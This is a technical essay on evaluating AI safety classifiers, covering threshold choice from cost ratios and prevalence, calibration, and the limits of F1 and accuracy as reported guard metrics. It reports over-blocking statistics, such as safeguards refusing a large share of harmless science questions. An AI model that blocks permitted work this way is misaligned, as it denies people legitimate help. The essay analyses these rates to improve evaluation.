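# Evaluating safety classifiers when deployment thresholds and costs are unknown

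## Scores, thresholds and the costs of two kinds of error

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation for harm, so that the surrounding software can flag it or let it through. Companies that run AI assistants use these classifiers to check incoming prompts for harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round the assistant's safety training), and to check the assistant's answers for harmful content. Some also run them over stored conversations to find past abuse.

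A developer usually builds a classifier once, and many teams then reuse it. A homework helper for ten-year-olds and a general chatbot receive different shares of harmful prompts, and wrongly blocking a question does a different amount of harm in each. Whoever tests the classifier before release doesn't know which thresholds these teams will choose or how much harm the classifier's mistakes will do in their products.

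### Where the score comes from

The current type of guard dates from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned one of Meta's small language models on three quarters of about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers and kept the rest for evaluation. The model receives an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and its first word of output is "safe" or "unsafe". The instruction also specifies whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's, which are different tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants supply them.

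A one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust, but it comes from numbers that can be turned into a score. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a value z for every token in its vocabulary. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which keeps only the values for the two verdict words and converts them to probabilities that sum to one.

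score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Evaluators still do essentially this. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) scored most of the rival guards from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. Their own classifier instead outputs 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and the largest serves as the overall score. Even if all 14 were accurate probabilities, the largest could be well below the probability that at least one category applies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that gives a new probability after every token of an answer, so a further rule is needed to decide when to act. A single threshold flags isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high values misses short harmful answers.

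### Two errors and what they cost

The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags an item. Sometimes the vendor sets it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that returns a ready-made flag, along with category scores that developers can use to route items themselves. Microsoft lets customers of its content filter choose the severity level at which it flags content.

A classifier can make two kinds of error at any threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag. At its default threshold of 0.5, Iris Content Guard flagged 199 of 1,716 safe requests in its developers' main test, a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. When Ovalle and colleagues raised the threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 5% of safe requests, it caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful ones, a miss rate of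 21.4%. With a limit of 10%, the miss rate was 11.4%. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and an operator can't decide where to set it from these two rates alone.

The right threshold depends on two facts about the deployment. One is prevalence, the share of harmful items in its traffic. In that test 46% of requests were harmful, and few real services have a share close to that. At the 5% setting, there were roughly 14 correct flags for each false one. In traffic with one harmful request in a thousand, the same error rates would give about 64 false flags for each correct one.

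The other is the cost ratio, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. People can estimate it without putting a sum of money on either error, by saying how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. But it is easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring costs from different baselines and finds this mistake in a well-known credit dataset. The dataset's cost table charges a bank for refusing a good borrower but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. The same mistake in moderation would be to count the time a reviewer spends on false alarms but not on correctly flagged items. The cost of a miss is the cost of letting a harmful item through minus the cost of flagging it, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of flagging a benign item minus the cost of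 letting it through.

### From costs to a threshold

Write p for the probability that an item is harmful, given its score and the traffic it came from. If the operator lets the item through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If the operator flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa, where "fa" stands for false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_fa

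Divide both sides by C_fa and write R for the cost ratio. The condition becomes p × R ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal, 0.091 when the cost ratio is 10, and just under 0.01 when it is 100. So it can be right to flag an item that is very probably benign. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

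The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers a classifier for prompts in Bangla, uses a threshold of 0.43 for its experiments and keeps one of 0.35 for deployments meant to catch more harmful prompts. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities for the traffic in question, these thresholds would imply that a miss is 1.3 or 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. Both ratios are remarkably low for missing a harmful prompt. The developers chose 0.43 by balancing the two kinds of error on a development set, so they probably did not intend the ratio it implies.

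Prevalence seems to have dropped out of the rule, but it is hiding inside p. Bayes' rule brings it out. With π for prevalence,

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(score | harmful) / P(score | benign)]

The first factor on the right is the prevalence odds. The second is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this score is for a harmful item than for a benign one. Its natural logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR, and it contains neither prevalence nor costs. Since p ≥ 1 / (1 + R) is the same condition as p / (1 − p) ≥ 1 / R, taking logarithms gives

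flag when LLR ≥ −θ, where θ = log(R × π / (1 − π))

The decision depends on the deployment only through θ, the application log-odds. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) derive the same rule in *The BOSARIS Toolkit* for speaker recognition, where the task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same voice. They also show that replacing prevalence and both costs with θ only rescales the expected cost, so it doesn't change which of two classifiers has the lower expected cost. A service with one harmful prompt in a thousand and a cost ratio of 10 should use practically the same threshold as one with one harmful prompt in a hundred and equal costs.

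This suggests that the classifier should supply the LLR and the deployer should supply θ. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, point out that the prevalence has to come from the deployer because it depends entirely on the application. A system can neither extract it from the input nor learn it from a typical training set. Guard models do learn a prevalence in training, but it is the wrong one for deployment. About 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's dataset were harmful. A prompt whose correct probability of being harmful is 50% in such a mix has an LLR near zero. On a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same prompt's true probability is about 0.1%. A deployer who knows the new prevalence can calculate this correction.

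### Three deployments, one set of scores

Three hypothetical deployments use the same classifier. The first is a public chatbot with little abuse, whose operator considers one miss as bad as ten false alarms. The second is a children's service with more abuse, whose operator considers a miss far worse than the chatbot's operator does. The third only sends items to a queue for human review, where a false alarm takes a minute or two of a reviewer's time.

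| Deployment | Prevalence | Cost ratio | Threshold on p | θ | Threshold on LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 0.1% | 10 | 9.1% | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Children's service | 1% | 100 | 0.99% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Queue for human review | 5% | 200 | 0.50% | 2.4 | −2.4 |

The chatbot should flag a prompt only if its score is at least about 100 times more probable for harmful prompts than for benign ones. For the children's service, it is enough that the score is more probable for harmful content than for benign content. The review queue should take in items even if their scores are up to about ten times more probable for benign items than for harmful ones.

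The error rates of Iris Content Guard show what happens if all three use the same threshold. The next table applies these rates to a million requests and weighs each miss as a number of false alarms, so a miss on the chatbot counts as 10. It assumes that the rates carry over from the test, which is doubtful because the test includes many harmless but borderline requests. Ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms.

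| Deployment | Flag nothing | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 10,000 | 52,000 | 101,000 | 999,000 |
| Children's service | 1,000,000 | 264,000 | 213,000 | 990,000 |
| Queue for human review | 10,000,000 | 2,190,000 | 1,240,000 | 950,000 |

Each deployment has its lowest cost in a different column. On these numbers, switching the classifier off would be better for the chatbot than running it at either threshold, and reading everything would be better for the review queue. Neither result rules out using the classifier, because the chatbot needs a much stricter threshold than the two in the table and the queue needs a looser one. Whether the scores are still useful at those thresholds is a separate question.

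Ovalle and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to fit a false-positive budget, and a team with a fixed number of reviewers has good reason to do so. Brümmer and colleagues argue that fixing the false-alarm rate is a crude way of setting prevalence and costs, and that a bad choice of rate does the same damage as a bad choice of either. Here, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% catches another 10% of harmful requests and flags another 5% of benign ones. Staying at 5% makes sense only if the prevalence odds times the cost ratio come to less than about one half. This product is 0.01 for the chatbot, 1 for the children's service and more than 10 for the queue, so a 5% limit for either of the last two would be inconsistent with the operator's own costs.

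A deployer can still find the lowest-cost threshold by searching a labelled sample of its own traffic, without using LLRs. But that threshold suits only one value of θ, so the deployer has to repeat the search whenever prevalence or costs change. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend that a system output probabilities when its costs are unknown during development, so that each user can then work out a threshold.

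### Discrimination and calibration

That advice works only if the numbers are right, and a classifier can sort items very well even when its numbers are badly wrong. Suppose the children's service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and two classifiers sort the prompts into the same three groups.

| Group | Prompts | Harmful | Actual share harmful | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
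| Low | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Middle | 900 | 27 | 3% | 3% | 0.1% |
| High | 100 | 64 | 64% | 64% | 76% |

The two classifiers have the same discrimination, meaning they rank harmful items above benign ones equally well, so any measure that uses only the order of the scores will be the same for both. They differ in calibration, which is whether the scores match the actual probability that an item is harmful. When they do match, a threshold computed from the costs of the two errors is the right one. Classifier B is overconfident, with log-odds double what they should be.

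With a cost ratio of 100, the service flags everything at or above 0.99%. Using A, it flags the middle and high groups, with 9 misses and 909 false alarms, for a cost of 1,809. Using B, it flags only the high group, with 36 misses and 36 false alarms, for a cost of 3,636, about twice as much. B has lost no information, since a threshold of 0.05% on its scores would reproduce A's decisions, but the service would need labelled data to discover that. A test at the usual threshold of 50% would not reveal the problem, because both classifiers flag the same 100 prompts there.

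A classifier can be well calibrated and still perform badly. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) gives the extreme case of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the prevalence. In this example, it would score every prompt at 1%, which is perfectly calibrated because exactly 1% of the prompts are harmful. The service would then flag all 10,000 prompts at a cost of 9,900, far worse than with the miscalibrated B.

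Real guards have tended to resemble B. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public datasets and found that several, including Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. One guard, WildGuard, reached an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct), yet its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but among the newer ones Ovalle and colleagues tested, those that reason in writing before giving a verdict still produce scores close to 0 or 1.

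The detection figures suggest that this is not only a calibration problem, so re-mapping the scores would not fully fix it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that Ovalle and colleagues prompted with their safety policy, catches 87.3% of harmful requests when it is allowed to flag 10% of safe ones, but only 46.6% when it is allowed to flag 5%. Evidently, a large share of harmful requests score nearly the same as a small share of safe ones. Re-mapping cannot separate a harmful request from a safe one that has the same score.

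## Stating the range of deployments before measuring

An evaluator who doesn't know where a classifier will be deployed can usually still rule out some conditions. For example, nobody expects half the prompts to a homework helper to be harmful, and few of its operators would consider a missed harmful prompt no worse than a wrongly blocked question. Limits on prevalence and cost ratio translate into limits on θ, the only quantity the best threshold depends on. These limits are best written down before testing, because an evaluator who sets them afterwards can choose a range in which a favoured classifier wins. Ferrer and colleagues similarly advise that a metric should depend only on the task and should not change after the results are known.

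### From two ranges to one

The logarithm in θ turns the two unknowns into a sum:

θ = log R + log(π / (1 − π))

The lowest θ therefore combines the lowest cost ratio with the lowest prevalence, and the highest θ combines the two highest values. Suppose a vendor sells only to schools. It expects 0.5% to 2% of prompts to be harmful, and its customers consider a miss 50 to 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The lowest θ is log 50 + log(0.005/0.995) = 3.9 − 5.3 = −1.4. The highest is log 200 + log(0.02/0.98) = 5.3 − 3.9 = 1.4. A developer that releases a classifier for anyone to download can set only very loose limits on θ.

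| | School vendor | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5% to 2% | 0.01% to 5% |
| Cost ratio | 50 to 200 | 1 to 1,000 |
| θ | −1.4 to 1.4 | −9.2 to 4.0 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to flag | 4 down to 0.24 | 10,000 down to 0.02 |

The school vendor has to show that its scores support good decisions over a 16-fold range of likelihood ratios. For the open release, the range is about 500,000-fold. At the strict end of that range, the false-alarm rate has to be below one in 10,000, and a few thousand benign test items are too few to confirm that.

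The limits for the open release are probably too far apart. The lowest θ describes a deployment where harm is very rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and a deployer in that position would have little reason to use a classifier. Severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. A filter for weapons questions might have a prevalence of 0.01% and a cost ratio of 1,000, while a filter for insults might have a prevalence of 5% and a cost ratio of 1. Their θ values are nearly the same, at −2.3 and −2.9. A better way to set the limits is to ask likely deployers for both numbers together, calculate θ for each pair, and use the range of the results.

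### Weighting the range

To average results over the range, the evaluator also needs weights. The simplest choice is to weight every θ between the limits equally. For the open release, this puts 30% of the weight above zero, where flagging everything has a lower expected cost than flagging nothing. Another choice seems just as neutral, which is to spread the weight evenly and independently over the log cost ratio and the log prevalence odds. It puts only 18% above zero, because fewer combinations of the two produce extreme values of θ. An evaluator with a list of likely customers can avoid this arbitrary choice by weighting each customer's θ by that customer's traffic.

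The unit of cost can matter more than the weights. In the earlier example, with Iris Content Guard at 5% false alarms, the review queue accounts for 87% of the combined cost of the three deployments, so a plain average depends little on results for the chatbot or the children's service. The average also counts every false alarm as equally costly, although blocking a user is hardly equal to taking a minute of a reviewer's time.

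Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends normalising the expected cost by dividing it by the cost of flagging everything or of flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A result of 1 means the classifier does no better than that fixed policy. The normalised costs are 5.2 for the chatbot, 0.27 for the children's service and 2.3 for the queue, so the chatbot now makes up two-thirds of the total. Normalised costs are better for finding out whether each customer gains from the classifier, but the evaluator should also report them separately, since one bad result can dominate the average.

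### Costs or a false-alarm budget

Operators can state what they want as costs or as a false-alarm budget, such as 1% or 0.1% of benign traffic. Costs are hard but possible to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies when a moderation system should send a language model's verdict to a human reviewer. It calculates the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error from the revenue a company loses when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, and the paper also tests ratios from 0.4 to 0.9. That range is about 0.8 wide on a natural-log scale, far narrower than the range for the open release. However, it reflects only the company's losses, not the harm to people who see the content.

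Their cost formula also contains the baseline mistake that Elkan warned about. It adds the full cost of an error when the system trusts a wrong verdict and subtracts the same cost when the system sends a wrong verdict to a reviewer, so it counts the loss twice. At a ratio of 0.64, a verdict is worth trusting if it has at least a 36% chance of being right, but the formula requires a 68% chance.

A budget requires no such estimates. An operator can even check it without labels when harm is rare, because the share of all traffic that the classifier flags puts a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. But every budget implies a cost ratio. The rule for the best threshold, solved for the cost ratio, gives

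R = (1 − π) / (π × likelihood ratio at the threshold)

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. The calculation below uses this operating point and treats the stronger classifier's flags as ground truth.

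One operating point doesn't determine the likelihood ratio at the threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it shows only that the implied cost ratio is between 13 and 4,500. Below 13, flagging nothing would cost less, and above 4,500, flagging everything would. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of harmful and benign conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 11 for a 1% budget and 118 for a 0.1% budget.

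| Prevalence | Cost ratio implied by a 1% budget | Cost ratio implied by a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 0.16 |

If two operators adopt the same 1% budget, but prevalence is 0.01% for the first and 1% for the second, they are acting as if a miss were 100 times worse for the first than for the second. An operator with a 0.1% budget and a prevalence of 5% is acting as if a miss were only a sixth as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few people would choose if asked directly.

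The implied cost ratio also changes when the classifier improves. Suppose a new version catches 95% of harmful cases at the same 1% false-alarm budget. Under the same assumption, the implied ratio at a prevalence of 0.1% rises from 90 to about 260, even though the operator's view of the harm hasn't changed. An operator whose actual ratio is 90 should raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, which would still catch 92%. Keeping the budget at 1% uses the whole improvement to catch more harm, without reducing the rate of false alarms.

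An operator who prefers to think in budgets can convert the budget into a cost ratio and check whether that ratio is believable, unless the budget comes from a fixed number of reviewers.

### Rates on real traffic

Published rates show that deployed settings differ widely. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guards trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules, and they mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) led to refusals in an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, or about 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic. Some of this improvement may come from counting queries instead of conversations, because a conversation can contain many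 queries.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide evidence that a refusal rate set on one mix of traffic doesn't carry over to another. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, both stayed within that 0.1% budget, but one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference.

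A flag rate also helps put an upper bound on prevalence, which is useful because direct estimates are scarce. If a classifier flags 0.05% of queries, correct flags make up at most 0.05% of queries. If it also catches at least half of the harmful queries, their prevalence is at most 0.1%. For θ to reach zero at that prevalence, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is quite plausible for weapons of mass destruction, but the bound doesn't apply to other harms or to the same harm on another company's service.

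Broader safeguards interrupt far more users. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively. They passed the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which makes a false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold. False alarms can also be more harmful than a refusal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate under 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers against copying, but notes that users may have to pay for legitimate requests that these classifiers block.

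OpenAI has given similar warnings. On the company Waxell's blog, Kelly quotes a September 2026 announcement in which OpenAI says its safeguards for the Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A warning like this doesn't help an evaluator choose a range, because it doesn't include the rate of these disruptions.

Averages over all traffic hide large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, so they must have affected more than a third of the questions. In a small test by seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. The overall figure of 5% would have badly misled a science tutoring service built on Fable 5.

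Willison (2026) quotes an even more uneven case, a Fable 5 safeguard against using the model to develop competing models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If these organisations sent all the affected traffic and made as many requests as the average organisation, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests.

The rates also change quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), by September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Published rates are therefore reasonable for deciding how wide a range should be, but they are a poor substitute for a deployer's own figure.

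### When deployments disagree about what is harmful

A range of θ covers operators who agree on which items are harmful but differ in how often they see them and how much they mind them. But operators often disagree about which items are harmful. Suppose a classifier gives weapons requests a score of 0.9, questions about safer use of illegal drugs 0.6, and veiled insults 0.3. A school that wants to flag all three can set the threshold at 0.3. A drug-advice charity wants to flag the weapons requests and the insults but not the drug questions, and no threshold will do that. Recalibration won't help either, because it keeps the order of the scores.

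Public test sets disagree in this way too. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. The largest version gets these F1 scores on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
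| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The Qwen team attributes the pattern to labelling policy, which is more permissive in the first two sets than in Aegis. The team's headline average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below the rival PolyGuard's 87.0. A deployer who knows its own policy can fairly choose a mode in advance, but choosing after seeing the test results overstates performance.

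The two modes are also closer to two thresholds than to two policies. To find controversial examples for training, the team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe items and picked out the items on which the models' verdicts conflicted. This finds borderline cases on a single scale from permissive to strict. Such a scale would suit a school that wants to be stricter about everything, but not the drug-advice charity. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) similarly objects that two fixed modes don't let an operator set a policy for each category. It overstates the problem in claiming that Qwen3Guard's text output rules out tuning a threshold, because the model is openly available and anyone who runs it can compute a score from the values for its verdict words.

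Adjusting the threshold for each policy does not close the gap in performance between policies. *FlexGuard* (2026) labelled test items under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm and chose a separate threshold for each on validation data. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose definition than under the strict one. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because a looser definition leaves fewer harmful items and F1 tends to fall when they are rarer. For this reason, Ferrer warns against comparing F1 across datasets with different prevalence.

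Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a policy that the operator writes. This lets the drug-advice charity describe its exception in words, which can change the order of the scores. But the guard may not apply every policy equally well. In the *FlexGuard* tests, GPT-5 received written criteria for each definition, and its F1 still varied by more than 8% between the best and worst definitions. An evaluator therefore needs separate labels and a separate range of θ for each policy, since a new definition of harm changes both the prevalence and the cost of a typical miss.

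Fable 5's biology classifier illustrates the difference between the two kinds of change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Raising the threshold could also have reduced that number, but it would have let through the lowest-scoring blocked requests, whether or not they were harmless.

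An operator can find out which change a deployment needs by looking at why items are hard to classify. Bachar and colleagues let the model answer either that the evidence was inconclusive or that the definition was inconclusive. Cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while unclear definitions prompt a revision of the policy or further training.

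## What accuracy and F1 at a fixed threshold leave out

Most published results for guard models give one number per test set, usually F1, at a single threshold. A deployer who has worked out a θ needs to know which θ that number applies to. Developers rarely state it, but the deployer can calculate it from the formulas and the share of harmful items in the test set.

### How developers report guards now

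Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. Its model card reports results on an in-house test set. For English answers, recall (the share of harmful items caught) is 69%, the false-alarm rate is 11% and F1 is 61%. The card gives neither a threshold nor the share of harmful items, but the three figures imply that about 16% of items were harmful. This estimate is rough because Meta averaged the figures over 13 categories of harm. At that share, Llama Guard 4 would classify about 86% of items correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that flagged nothing.

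The headline figure in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is the average F1 discussed earlier, which uses the better-scoring verdict mode for each set. The Qwen team reports that 61% of prompts in an in-house Chinese set are harmful, but doesn't give the harmful share for the public sets behind its English average.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard starts with "multi-policy accuracy". The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all of them. The larger version scores 46.3%, which is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If errors were independent, 95% accuracy on each of 15 policies would produce a score of 46%, and so would 68% accuracy on each of two. OpenAI also reports F1 on two public sets, 82.9% on its own moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a collection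 of prompts to a public chatbot.

The model library Ollama lists an aggregate safety F1 of 0.79 for IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, slightly below the 0.81 for version 3.3. Previously, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, 2024) reported an AUC of 0.871 as the headline result for harmful content. AUC measures how well scores rank items and needs no threshold. Llama Guard's documentation has changed in a similar way. The version 3 card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, explains how to turn the probability of the first output token into a score and apply a threshold to it. The version 4 card describes only the text verdict.

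Independent comparisons follow the same convention. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tests guards on 7,232 prompts from three public sets. The company converted every output to "safe" or "unsafe" and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. It also prompted two general-purpose models for a score, but used only the label in the headline result. The article charts the two kinds of error separately and advises readers to choose a guard according to which error is worse for their product.

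| Guard or comparison | Headline metric | Threshold | Share of harmful test items | Results based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Recall, false-alarm rate, F1 | Not given | Not given (about 16% implied for English) | Verdicts |
| Qwen3Guard | Average F1 | Better of two modes on each set | Given for one in-house set | Three-way verdicts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Multi-policy accuracy | Model's own verdict | Not given | Verdicts after reasoning |
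| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Aggregate F1 | Model's own yes or no | Not given | Verdicts |
| Artificial Analysis | Average F1 | Each model's own verdict | 7% in ToxicChat, 44% in XSTest | Verdicts |

All four guards have open weights, so a user with the right hardware can still compute scores. But someone with only the published results can't tell how a guard would perform at any other threshold.

### The formulas and the costs they assume

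All of these metrics come from four counts: harmful items flagged (true positives, TP), harmful items missed (false negatives, FN), benign items flagged (false positives, FP) and benign items let through (true negatives, TN).

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

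balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Recall ignores false alarms, so flagging everything gives a perfect score. Because precision ignores misses, a guard can score well by flagging only the few items it is most confident about. The other three metrics combine both errors, but each gives them a different relative weight.

Accuracy is the simplest. With π for the share of harmful items in the test,

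1 − accuracy = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate

The right-hand side is the expected cost per item when a miss and a false alarm each cost 1. Accuracy therefore describes one point of the cost function, where the two errors have equal costs and prevalence is that of the test set. At that point, θ is log(π / (1 − π)), which is 0 on a balanced test set, −0.2 on XSTest (a hand-built set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words), and −2.6 on ToxicChat. When two developers report accuracy on test sets with different prevalence, their figures describe different deployments.

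Balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, however common harmful items are. Ferrer shows that this is equivalent to setting the cost of each error to the inverse of its class's frequency. Its θ is therefore always 0. On a test with 7% harmful items, a miss counts as much as 13 false alarms, and at a prevalence of 0.1% it would count as much as 999. This weighting suits the children's service from the first example, whose θ is 0.01, but not the public chatbot, whose θ is −4.6.

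F1 has no fixed θ. To find the one it implies, rewrite the denominator 2TP + FP + FN as TP + FP + the number of harmful items, which is constant. Catching one more harmful item then adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, while each extra false alarm adds 1 to the denominator. If catching that item brings k extra false alarms, F1 stays the same when 2 = F1 × (1 + k), which gives

k = 2 / F1 − 1

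A miss counts as much as 1.2 false alarms when F1 is 0.9, 3 when it is 0.5, and 19 when it is 0.1. The implied θ is the log of the product of this ratio and the test set's prevalence odds. The cost ratio therefore depends on how well the guard performs, even though the harm from a missed prompt does not.

Ferrer criticizes F1 for rewarding flagging for its own sake. In one of her examples, 100 of 1,000 items are harmful and three classifiers each make 90 errors, so all have an accuracy of 91%. The classifier with no misses and 90 false alarms has an F1 of 0.69, the one with 45 of each error has 0.55, and the one with 90 misses and no false alarms has 0.18. Flagging everything also gives 0.18, despite making 900 errors. Many safety teams would probably rank the first three classifiers in the same order as F1 does. But a team that cares more about misses can express this directly as a cost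 ratio, which also lets it choose how much more a miss counts than a false alarm.

### One guard at four prevalences

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and flags 5% of benign ones. On a balanced test of 2,000 items, it makes 900 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 94.7%. On a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it makes 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, and precision falls to 1.8%.

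| Harmful share | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 7% | 57.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% | 93% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 26.3% | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The guard has the same two error rates in every row. Accuracy rises slightly as harm becomes rarer, because benign items make up more of the total and the guard misclassifies them slightly less often. By the third row, accuracy is below what flagging nothing would achieve. Ferrer and colleagues recommend always reporting such a baseline next to accuracy, whereas normalised cost already includes one.

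F1 reflects the many false alarms because it ignores the benign items that the guard correctly lets through. But its fall from 92.3% to 3.5% doesn't mean that the guard has become worse at telling harmful items from benign ones, and the guard may still be worth using. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it produces about 55 false flags for each correct one. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the normalised cost is 0.15 and the guard is well worth using. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, the normalised cost is 5.1 and the operator should switch the guard off or raise its threshold. Precision is 1.8% and F1 is 3.5% in both cases.

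### Averaging F1 over test sets

The same effect distorts averages. Suppose a second guard, Y, catches 80% of harmful items and flags 1.5% of benign ones, and neither its error rates nor those of the first guard, X, change between test sets. Their F1 then changes only with the mix of harmful and benign items.

| Test set | X (90% recall, 5% false alarms) | Y (80% recall, 1.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
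| 7% harmful, like ToxicChat | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| 44% harmful, like XSTest | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| 100% harmful | 94.7 | 88.9 |
| Average of the first two | 81.0 | 84.0 |
| Average with two all-harmful sets added | 87.8 | 86.4 |

Y scores higher on the first two sets, but X scores higher once the suite includes two sets with only harmful prompts. Two of the seven sets in Qwen3Guard's English prompt average, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, also contain no benign prompts, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 100 on both.

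The average combines scores from sets with different implied θ. For X, θ is −2.0 on the first set and −0.1 on the second. On an all-harmful set it is infinite, because false alarms can't occur. Lowering the threshold improves the score on the first set only if the extra items flagged are at least seven times as probable under "harmful" as under "benign". On the second set, they need only be about equally probable under both, and on the all-harmful set, flagging more items always improves the score. No single deployment has all three values of θ, so the average doesn't measure how well a guard would work in a deployment with any one of them.

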